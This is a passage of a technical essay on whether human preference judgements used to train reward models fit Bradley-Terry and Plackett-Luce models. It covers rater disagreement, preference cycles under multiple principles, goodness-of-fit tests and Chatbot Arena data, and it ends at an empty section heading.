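Pooling is harmless if all raters share the same scores, apart from a constant that may differ from rater to rater.

Pooled judgements follow Plackett-Luce if all raters share the same scores, but they can also follow it when raters differ. Suppose each rater has a fixed opinion of every response, made up of a common score plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the pool follows Plackett-Luce exactly, and the randomness comes from which rater answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly treat ordinary noise as one form of hidden context. Large disagreements can therefore fit the model, provided that a rater's liking for one response doesn't help predict their liking for another. This condition fails if, for example, some raters consistently prefer shorter responses.

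If all raters rank the responses in the same order, pooling also preserves that order. Each rater's preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and averaging over raters who share an order keeps that property, so the pooled preferences have no majority cycle. The pooled model can then be wrong only about the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Mild preferences also cause little misfit, because the curve is nearly straight around 50%. If the three groups in the first example had weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1 instead of 9, 3 and 1, the pooled majorities would shrink from 53.3% to 50.3%. The cycle would remain, but equal scores would fit the pool almost perfectly.

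### Why raters disagree

Whether real raters resemble these harmless cases has to be checked against data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Most of the prompts came from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who chose the response they preferred or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

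A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one preference was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have seen more agreement than there was in the full set of ratings.

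To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. The percentages below total more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
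| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate text in a response | 14% | 24% |

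Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. On a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another prompt, an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, could sensibly be read in two ways. In one response the model described itself as a robust server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited.

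Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters. The taxonomy only partly supports this. Its error class covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters miss or forgive, but it has no category for a rater who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. If a careless rater chose at random between a long answer and a short one, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. They inferred the causes from the texts, and their labels agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). The study does show that most diverging pairs give a reasonable person something to disagree about.

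### Reward models that miss the division

The same team then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every rater's judgement as a separate example, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs per dataset. If the scores reflected disagreement, the gap between the two responses' scores should have been smaller on diverging pairs.

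The gaps were about as large on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. When the team compared a randomly chosen diverging pair with a randomly chosen agreed one, the Bradley-Terry models gave the diverging pair the smaller gap between 44% and 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly behaved similarly. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, but only 0.86 where most raters had declared a tie.

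These models made divided raters look united, which is the opposite of the mistake in the examples above. There, a perfect fit to evenly divided raters would give a gap of zero and make them look indifferent. Majority labels explain part of the error here, because they record a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems take the majority vote before training.

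But models trained on every judgement did no better, so majority labels cannot be the whole explanation. The selection of pairs may have contributed. A diverging pair had to include at least one significant preference, which favours pairs whose responses differ noticeably. A reward model's scores may reflect the size of that difference but not people's disagreement about its value.

The text contains some information about whether raters will disagree. Models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed to predict a spread of opinions scored between 58% and 65% on the same test. If disagreement came entirely from random slips unrelated to the responses, no model could beat 50%. These scores are evidence against pure noise, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement is real, because slips may be more common on difficult pairs.

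### Raters in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for differences in a much broader population. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each sample representative of its country in age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four responses to each. One response was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values.

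Most prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. The team averaged each participant's choices into a position on each scale. In every country the positions clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers of people fell in all four corners. The distributions looked much alike across countries, so on these everyday prompts the two scales explained differences within countries but not between them. Sorting raters by nationality would therefore do little to separate these tastes.

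The spread of positions overstates how much lasting tastes differ. A typical participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, and the main analysis dropped every choice of the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which would leave five or six choices across both scales. With so few choices, people with identical tastes would end up in different corners by chance. The countries differ more clearly in how often participants chose the default, which Indian participants did only 35% of the time.

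The responses on offer also limit how much disagreement raters can show. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 21 language models for ordinary answers in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a region that covered only 41% of the participants' positions. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would not. If all four responses are secular, raters cannot express that difference and will look more alike than they are.

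The team therefore asked a model to write several responses at once, with diverse values, and used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data have only one rater per prompt, so one cannot tell from them whether a population is divided or indifferent on any particular prompt.

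### How much of the disagreement is error

Raters get tired, misread prompts and miss mistakes. The argument for pooling is that averaging removes these errors. If each rater independently picks the better of two responses 65% of the time, a majority of 11 raters picks it 85% of the time and a majority of 101 raters 99.9% of the time. Halpern and colleagues grant that treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

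OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) found evidence of broad agreement even on contentious prompts. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to prompts where the ideal answer was a matter of opinion. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a language model that applied OpenAI's written rules. Disagreements with the model were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI nevertheless acknowledges that, for some disagreements, no single default will satisfy everyone.

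A follow-up seems to show the effect of averaging. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned criteria that participants had written or rated into a score for each response, then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The score predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs.

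We would expect that improvement if individuals made random errors around a shared order, but also if they had firm and opposing views. Suppose 65% of raters always prefer A and 35% always prefer B. A score that favours A will match individual judgements 65% of the time and the majority judgement every time. Accuracy improves because averaging removes the minority's preference, even though no rater has made an error.

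Differences in carelessness can also break the model, even when raters have the same underlying preferences. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, and so prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the first two figures fall to 82% and the last to 89%. Under Bradley-Terry, the two 82% figures would imply 95.4% for A over C. The pooled preferences still rank A above B and B above C, so a majority vote among enough raters would recover that order.

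With the three groups from the first example, a larger sample instead makes the cycle clearer, because averaging reduces the chance variation but not the cycle. In a vote among 1,001 randomly chosen raters, A beats B about 98% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A equally often.

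## How several principles can break the model

Even one rater's judgements may not fit any set of scores if the rater applies several principles. Whether a fit exists depends on how the rater combines the principles, because conflict between them is not enough to rule one out.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under the roof, and a rater compares three responses:

- A gives full instructions for spraying the nest from a ladder, and slightly exaggerates how well this works.
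- B explains how to find a professional and prepare for the visit, but falsely states that removing a nest yourself is illegal.
- C mentions only that sprays exist and that the risk depends on the nest's height and size.

The rater gives each response a mark from 1 to 3 on each principle, and each principle produces a different order.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
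| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### When one score is enough

If the rater counts harmlessness twice and the other principles once, the totals are 7 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C. If the log odds of each preference equal the difference between the totals, the rater prefers B to C 73% of the time, C to A 73% of the time and B to A 88% of the time, as Bradley-Terry requires.

This works for any fixed weights. If w is the weight of a principle and m is a response's mark on it, the log odds of preferring A to B are

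$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(m_i(A)-m_i(B)\bigr)=\sum_i w_i\,m_i(A)-\sum_i w_i\,m_i(B).$$

The right-hand side is a score for A minus a score for B, so the log odds around every loop add up to zero, no matter how sharply the principles conflict.

The weights can also differ between prompts. Harmlessness may matter a lot for a question about wasps and hardly at all for a limerick. Raters only compare responses that share a prompt, and the reward model takes that prompt as input, so it can learn a different trade-off for each kind of request.

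A rater who doesn't simply add up the marks can still give each response a value of its own, for example by using its worst mark or by deducting ten points if it falls below a safety minimum. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that choices are transitive whenever the chooser values each option separately and picks the one with the higher value. For Bradley-Terry to hold as well, the difference between two responses' values must equal the log odds of preferring the first to the second.

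### When the weights depend on the pair

Suppose the rater picks whichever response is better on more principles. A beats B on helpfulness and honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and harmlessness, and C beats A on harmlessness and honesty. The rater therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A rater who counts how many principles favour each response treats a lead of two marks the same as a lead of one, so each mark in a two-mark lead counts half as much. The principles' weights therefore change from pair to pair. If the weights were fixed and equal, all three responses would total 6 and the rater would be indifferent between them.

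If the rater follows the counting rule 90% of the time, the log odds around the loop add up to 6.59. As with the three pooled groups, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal. A rater who instead picked one principle at random for each comparison and followed it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A each two-thirds of the time, like a pool of three raters with one principle each.

OpenAI's written instructions for evaluating InstructGPT can also produce a cycle, because they put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness except when a response is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Suppose answer A to a history question is short and correct, B adds useful detail and one small error, and C adds more detail and a second small error. If neither addition alone makes an answer much more helpful, a rater who follows the instructions must prefer A to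 B and B to C. If the two additions together make C much more helpful than A, and two small errors still make it only slightly less truthful, the rater must also prefer C to A.

Tversky worked out exactly which rules of this kind avoid cycles. In what Tversky calls the additive difference model, a person takes the difference between two options on each dimension, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. The person prefers A to B if

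$$\sum_i \varphi_i\bigl(m_i(A)-m_i(B)\bigr) > 0,$$

where each φ is a continuous, increasing function that treats leads and deficits symmetrically. The weighted sum is the case where every φ is a straight line. Counting principles is an extreme case where each φ jumps from −1 to +1.

Tversky proved that, with three or more dimensions, choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every function φ is a straight line. With two dimensions, the two functions may be curved but must be identical apart from a change of unit. With one dimension, choices are always transitive.

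With three principles, if the sum in the formula also gives the log odds, either a majority cycle is possible somewhere or Bradley-Terry holds exactly. The weakest condition on pairs then implies the strongest. But the theorem covers every combination of marks a response could have, so a particular set of four responses may contain no cycle even if one of the functions is curved.

With two principles, preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming cycles. Suppose the log odds are the sum of the cubed differences in helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The response with the higher total score always wins more often, so there are no cycles. But a one-mark lead on one principle, with the other tied, gives log odds of 1, while a two-mark lead gives 8 instead of the 2 that Bradley-Terry would require.

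Tversky argued that people are more likely to value each option separately when they see the options one at a time, and to compare them dimension by dimension when the information is arranged that way. His example was an election in which candidates either give separate speeches or answer each issue in turn. He did not test this claim in the paper, but if it is right, asking raters which of two responses is better on each principle makes cycles more likely than asking them to grade each response alone.

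### The original experiments

The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when criteria conflict. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he concluded that in many economic situations no measure of utility could represent people's preferences even approximately.

*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners X, Y and Z, whose merits followed the same pattern as the wasp responses. From best to worst, the partners ranked X, Y, Z in intelligence, Y, Z, X in beauty and Z, X, Y in wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, the cycle expected if they picked whichever partner was better on more criteria.

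All 17 circles ran in the predicted direction, which is stronger evidence than their number. Students choosing at random would produce circles 25% of the time, but half of those would run the other way. The two directions would also be equally likely if each student followed their own Bradley-Terry model and made the three choices independently. The chance of all 17 circles running in the predicted direction would then be about 1 in 131,000. Differences between students cannot explain the result either, because each circle came from a single student's choices.

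Moscati reports that some economists blamed the lack of a tie option. But students who tossed a coin between equally attractive partners would have produced circles in both directions.

May's result does not prove that any student would choose in a circle more often than not. A student who preferred X to Y 95% of the time, Y to Z 95% of the time, and X to Z 50% of the time would produce the predicted circle 45% of the time and the reverse circle 0.1% of the time. That pattern breaks Bradley-Terry but satisfies weak transitivity. This may be why Tversky later listed May's experiment among those that found no significant violation of weak transitivity.

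Other early experiments found few stable circular preferences. Moscati describes one by the economist Andreas Papandreou, in which 18 students repeatedly chose between packages of tickets. At most 101 of 810 cases contradicted a probabilistic form of transitivity. In another, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to compare the seriousness of 13 crimes twice, two months apart. Rose found 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur, which he blamed on carelessness or random error. The students were judging by only one criterion, so Tversky's theorem gives no reason to expect stable circles.

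Tversky looked for stable circles by repeating the same choices many times. The first experiment used five gambles, a to e. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00, and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24. Students saw prizes as numbers but chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and by the chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart.

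Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, five of them significantly. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under Bradley-Terry, these odds multiply to 385 to 1 for a over e, or 99.7%, but the student chose a over e only 15% of the time.

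The second experiment was closer to judging by principles. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students tended to ignore small differences in ability and follow large ones, and Tversky built new sets of applicants around each student's apparent threshold. In the main test, 30.7% of their triples were circular. The best-fitting choice probabilities that allowed no majority cycles predicted 19.9%, and Tversky's threshold rule predicted 30.2%. None of the students realised they had chosen in circles.

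These experiments show that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because Tversky screened the participants and designed the options to produce cycles. The spacing of the options also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles. Only 6 did so when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller.

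Psychologists still disagree about what the gambling results mean. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's analysis did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. One difficulty is that a person whose tastes change between sessions can produce a majority cycle overall while having a consistent order at every moment.

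That explanation matters for deciding whether people hold circular preferences, but a single set of scores cannot reproduce a majority cycle, whatever causes the cycle.

### How often principles conflict in training data

Raters of language models rarely judge the same three responses in every combination, so their data seldom allow tests like these. We can still ask how often principles favour different responses. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

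The team used 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules. They include being as helpful as possible, not endorsing conspiracy theories, protecting free speech and respecting non-Western perspectives. For each principle separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged either that one response followed it better or that neither clearly did. The team ran each comparison in both orders and dropped the few cases where the order changed the answer.

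Buyl and colleagues sorted the pairs into three classes:

- In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and no principle opposes it.
- In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses.
- In indifference, no principle favours either response.

About 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts. In one, a user asked how to convince a friend that atheism was right. The first response asked whether it would help to know how belief in God could be good for the friend, and the second asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged that the first better followed the principles of balancing both sides and avoiding harm, while the second was more helpful and obedient. The human rater chose the first.

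Even when the conflict rate is 15% to 20%, the other pairs can still form cycles. A could beat B on helpfulness alone, B could beat C on harmlessness alone, and C could beat A on honesty alone, if all the other differences were too small for the judge to register. Every pair would count as a consensus, but the three preferences would form a cycle. Conversely, a fixed weighted sum produces no cycles, however many pairs involve conflicts.

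The team also measured how often labels went against a consensus, which they call arbitrariness.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Human raters, more helpful | – | 20.0% |
| Human raters, safer | – | 14.0% |
| Two reward models trained by the team | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
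| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The human figures are compatible with a single score. Bradley-Terry predicts that the worse response will sometimes win, and a lead of 0.9 points would produce 28.9% upsets. "Arbitrary" may also be too harsh. A consensus can consist of one principle and 20 abstentions, and the raters did not have the list of principles. A rater who chose the better-written response might have had a good reason that none of the 21 principles covers.

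The figures also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o almost never opposed the consensus because the consensus came from its own judgements. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o could favour its perspective over human values. They also acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, takes judgement. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a similar argument about principles in general. A label records which response won, but not how the rater interpreted the principles or weighed them against each other.

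To find out which principles prevailed, Buyl and colleagues treated them as competitors. Whenever two principles conflicted, the one that favoured the rater's choice won. The team then gave each principle c a priority w by fitting

$$P(c \text{ wins against } c') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. On the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, as we might expect from data about harmlessness. No principle won all its conflicts.

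These priorities are not the weights of a weighted sum. In one pair, five principles, including human equality and human rights, favoured one response, and only avoiding professional advice favoured the other. The rater chose the first response, which counted as a win for each of the five over avoiding professional advice, although any one of them might have lost to it alone. The formula also assumes that the principles fit on one scale, so it would not show a cycle among them. And because GPT-4o recorded only which response was better on a principle, not by how much, we cannot tell from the data whether raters used fixed weights or changed them from pair to pair.

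### Labels collected under different instructions

Developers can make the model fit poorly even if every rater combines principles consistently. They may ask raters to choose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, then pool the answers. If the reward model's input doesn't include which question was asked, it has to fit both kinds of answer with a single score for each response.

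Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry weights of 9, 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and 1, 3 and 9 for harmlessness. If raters compare A with B and B with C for helpfulness, but A with C for harmlessness, they prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% and C to A 90%. The pooled labels form a majority cycle, although the labels under each instruction fit Bradley-Terry perfectly.

Using both instructions equally often for every pair doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a response is three points ahead on helpfulness and one point behind on harmlessness. It wins 95% of the helpfulness comparisons and 27% of the harmlessness comparisons, so it wins 61% overall. Averaging the two scores would put it one point ahead and predict 73%.

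For small leads, the curve is nearly straight, so the mixed labels behave much like a weighted sum in which each principle's weight is roughly its share of the labels. A developer who collects twice as many helpfulness labels as harmlessness labels for the same pairs will give helpfulness about twice the weight, perhaps unintentionally.

A single Plackett-Luce model can still fit judgements made under several principles if the prompt reveals which instruction applied. A reward model can often distinguish prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks and learn a different trade-off for each. Misfit arises when similar prompts appear under both instructions. Including the applicable principle in the reward model's input would remove this source of misfit.

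PKU-SafeRLHF provides some evidence of how much instructions matter, because it has separate labels for the more helpful response, the safer response and the better response overall. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles using each type of label. About 26% of pairs of principles changed order between the overall and helpfulness labels, and about 32% between the overall and safety labels. These figures also depend on GPT-4o's judgements, but they suggest that labels from one instruction are a poor substitute for labels from another.

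### Asking raters for their criteria

The CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, records how raters in OpenAI's 19-country survey ranked responses and which criteria they cared about. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, and for each one ranked four responses and then rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the response should meet the criterion, and a negative rating meant that it should not. Ratings further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

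After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

The scoring rule is a weighted sum. Each criterion that a response meets adds its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the team divides the total by the highest achievable score. Before the division, a criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 12 points, while one rated 6 by only the participant who wrote it adds 6. The weights vary by prompt but are the same for every pair of responses to a prompt, so each response gets one score.

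In the follow-up test, these scores predicted just over 60% of individual choices and matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. The 685 raters from the original survey and 297 new ones ranked three responses to each prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version of it rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and one rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

The criteria clearly contain information about what people prefer, even people who had no part in writing them. The individual result is compatible with a shared score, since even perfect scores would predict only 60% of choices if every gap were 0.4 points. It is equally compatible with raters who have opposing views, or whose weights depend on the pair. Hitzig and colleagues used the crowd's average ratings rather than each person's own, so the prediction for someone who wanted a clear stance might come from a score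 that penalised one. Scoring responses with each person's own ratings would better test whether individuals use a weighted sum.

The 75% figure does not rule out cycles either. The team built the crowd's order by averaging each response's position across raters, which is equivalent to the voting rule called the Borda count. This method always produces an order without cycles, even if the majority preferences between pairs form one. Individual rankings cannot contain a cycle because participants ranked the responses together. May's students could choose in a cycle only because they saw two partners at a time.

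Larger score gaps did predict more reliable choices, but errors on different pairs could cancel out, as they could in Anthropic's similar check. The rankings in the dataset could be used to test directly whether Plackett-Luce fits.

The choice of responses may also have made the scores agree more with the crowd's order, since one of the three responses was a rewrite designed to meet the criteria. On the original four responses, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs, although the same participants had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two figures are hard to compare because the sets of responses differed.

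The exact weights seem to have mattered little. The team also made a shorter list for each prompt, usually of four popular and compatible criteria, and counted how many each response met. The count matched the crowd's order for 76% of pairs, about the same as the full weighted sum. Good predictions from the weighted sum are therefore weak evidence that raters share its weights.

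## What tests on human judgements have found

Accurate predictions alone don't show whether the model fits, so we need to compare its accuracy with how accurately probabilities that don't have to come from scores can predict the same judgements.

### Comparing the model with unrestricted probabilities

The standard is a model with no structure. It gives every compared pair its own win rate, equal to the observed one, and no other win rates make the data more likely. An analyst then fits Bradley-Terry to the same judgements and calculates the likelihood ratio statistic:

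$$G = 2\log\frac{\text{likelihood with unrestricted win rates}}{\text{likelihood under Bradley-Terry}}.$$

If the Bradley-Terry model is true and raters have judged each pair many times, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The mean of this distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which are the number of free win rates minus the number of free scores. A value of G far above that mean is evidence against the model.

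In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 60% of the time each. The best-fitting scores predict 56.7%, 56.7% and 63.3%. With 100 judgements of each pair, G is 1.3 on one degree of freedom, and chance alone produces a value that large about a quarter of the time. G reaches the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 only with about 290 judgements of each pair.

For complete rankings, the unrestricted model gives every possible order its own probability. The degrees of freedom then show how much a given kind of data can test.

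| Judgements on one prompt | Free probabilities | Free scores | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of responses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favourite of four responses | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All six pairs of four responses | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Complete rankings of four responses | 23 | 3 | 20 |

Much training data is of the kind in the first row, where the model fits every possible result. Asking raters for their favourite of four does not test the model either, because some set of scores reproduces any split of the votes.

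Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove a general version of this limit for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a match. Their tests cannot detect misfit if the compared pairs form no loops. The versions for uneven data also miss an inconsistent triple if raters rarely compared any of its pairs.

In their simulations, these tests detected misfit far better than a 1940 test that counts circular triples. Counting may work poorly because misfit can leave the share of circular triples almost unchanged. In the 60% example, independently judged triples are circular 24% of the time, compared with 22% in the earlier case where Bradley-Terry held exactly.

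With enough data, even a trivial misfit will produce a statistically significant result. To measure the size of the misfit, we can subtract the degrees of freedom from G, which removes roughly the part due to chance, and convert the rest into bits per judgement. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the 60% example, the true misfit is about 0.0032 bits per judgement.

### Cycles that chance produces

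Someone who finds a majority cycle among a handful of raters has not refuted the model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied raters who each draw one ranking from what they call the Luce model. They distinguish it by name from Plackett-Luce, but its formula for rankings is the same as the Plackett-Luce formula used here. With n responses and at least three raters, they proved that

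$$P(\text{some majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

provided that the responses' weights stay within fixed positive bounds. The constants depend on those bounds and on the number of raters. As responses multiply, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain, even though every ranking comes from one model with one set of scores.

For example, suppose three raters rank three responses of equal weight. Their majorities form a cycle only if one rater picks A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B, or if each picks a different one of the other three orders. The probability of this is 12/216, or 5.6%. Now suppose there are 300 responses, split into 100 separate triples. Under Plackett-Luce, each triple has an independent 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is 99.7%.

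Unequal weights make majority cycles rarer but do not prevent them. When three raters rank three responses with weights of 9, 3 and 1, a cycle occurs 0.8% of the time, so it takes more responses than with equal weights before a cycle becomes likely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences. This is true if a developer wants to represent only the preferences of the raters sampled. But under Plackett-Luce, the population they came from has no majority cycle, so any cycle in the sample is due to chance. Adding raters makes such cycles disappear if the responses stay the same and their weights all differ. A cycle is evidence against the model only if it is too strong or too persistent for chance to explain.

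Simulation can show how much cyclic structure chance alone would produce if the Bradley-Terry model held. The analyst fits the model, then uses it to generate thousands of artificial datasets, each with the same pairs and the same number of judgements per pair, and measures the cyclic structure in each. The method also works when there are too few judgements per pair for the chi-squared approximation.

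Failing to find a significant violation does not establish transitivity, because the sample may be too small, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda therefore makes a violation of weak transitivity the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it is positive evidence of transitivity. Suppose the observed rates are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C, and 69.2% for A over C, which is the rate Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two. By Toyoda's formula, about 53 judgements of each pair are enough to reject a violation at the 5% level. But rejecting a violation establishes only the weakest of the conditions on pairs, and does not show whether the cycle sums are zero.

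### The Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the likelihood ratio and the simulation method to public data from Chatbot Arena, which contain 57,477 contests among 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models and 74 compared pairs, with 15,001 votes, or about 200 per pair. The 32 models have 31 free scores, and subtracting these from the 74 pairs gives the test 43 degrees of freedom.

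Xing split the observed log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic share is the remainder's fraction of the total squared log odds, with pairs weighted more heavily if they have more votes. It would be one-ninth, or 11%, in the 60% example, and it was 4.2% in the Arena votes. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one dataset in twenty. Under that model, the probability of a share at least as high as the real one is about 0.8%. The likelihood ratio test gave nearly the same probability, 0.7% (G = 70.6).

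The misfit is detectable but small. Subtracting the 43 degrees of freedom from G leaves 27.6, or about 0.0013 bits per vote. That is less than half the misfit in the 60% example. For win rates near 50%, this equals an error of about two percentage points in the model's predictions.

The finding is fairly robust to the choice of pairs. It remained significant when Xing set the minimum at 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 votes (p = 0.008). It depends more on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the result was no longer significant once rarely compared pairs were also included. Xing suggests that the ties diluted the signal with uninformative votes. Still, the evidence for misfit comes mainly from votes in which people preferred one side.

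The simulation also treats all votes as independent. If some users voted many times on the same pairs, real votes would vary more by chance than simulated ones, and the p-values would be too small.

A bigger difficulty is that the votes compare language models across many prompts, rather than responses to one prompt. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for poems and a third for mathematics. All raters have the same scores for each kind, and these scores rank three language models A-B-C on code, B-C-A on poems and C-A-B on mathematics. The pooled votes can then form a majority cycle, just as pooling three groups of raters did. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could fit all three kinds perfectly. Xing acknowledges that pooling prompts and raters can itself create cyclic patterns.

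Pooling prompts can also hide misfit, because a cycle in raters' preferences on one prompt cancels the opposite cycle on another. The 0.0013-bit figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the misfit within a single prompt, which is the misfit that matters for a reward model.

### Other data from people and from AI raters

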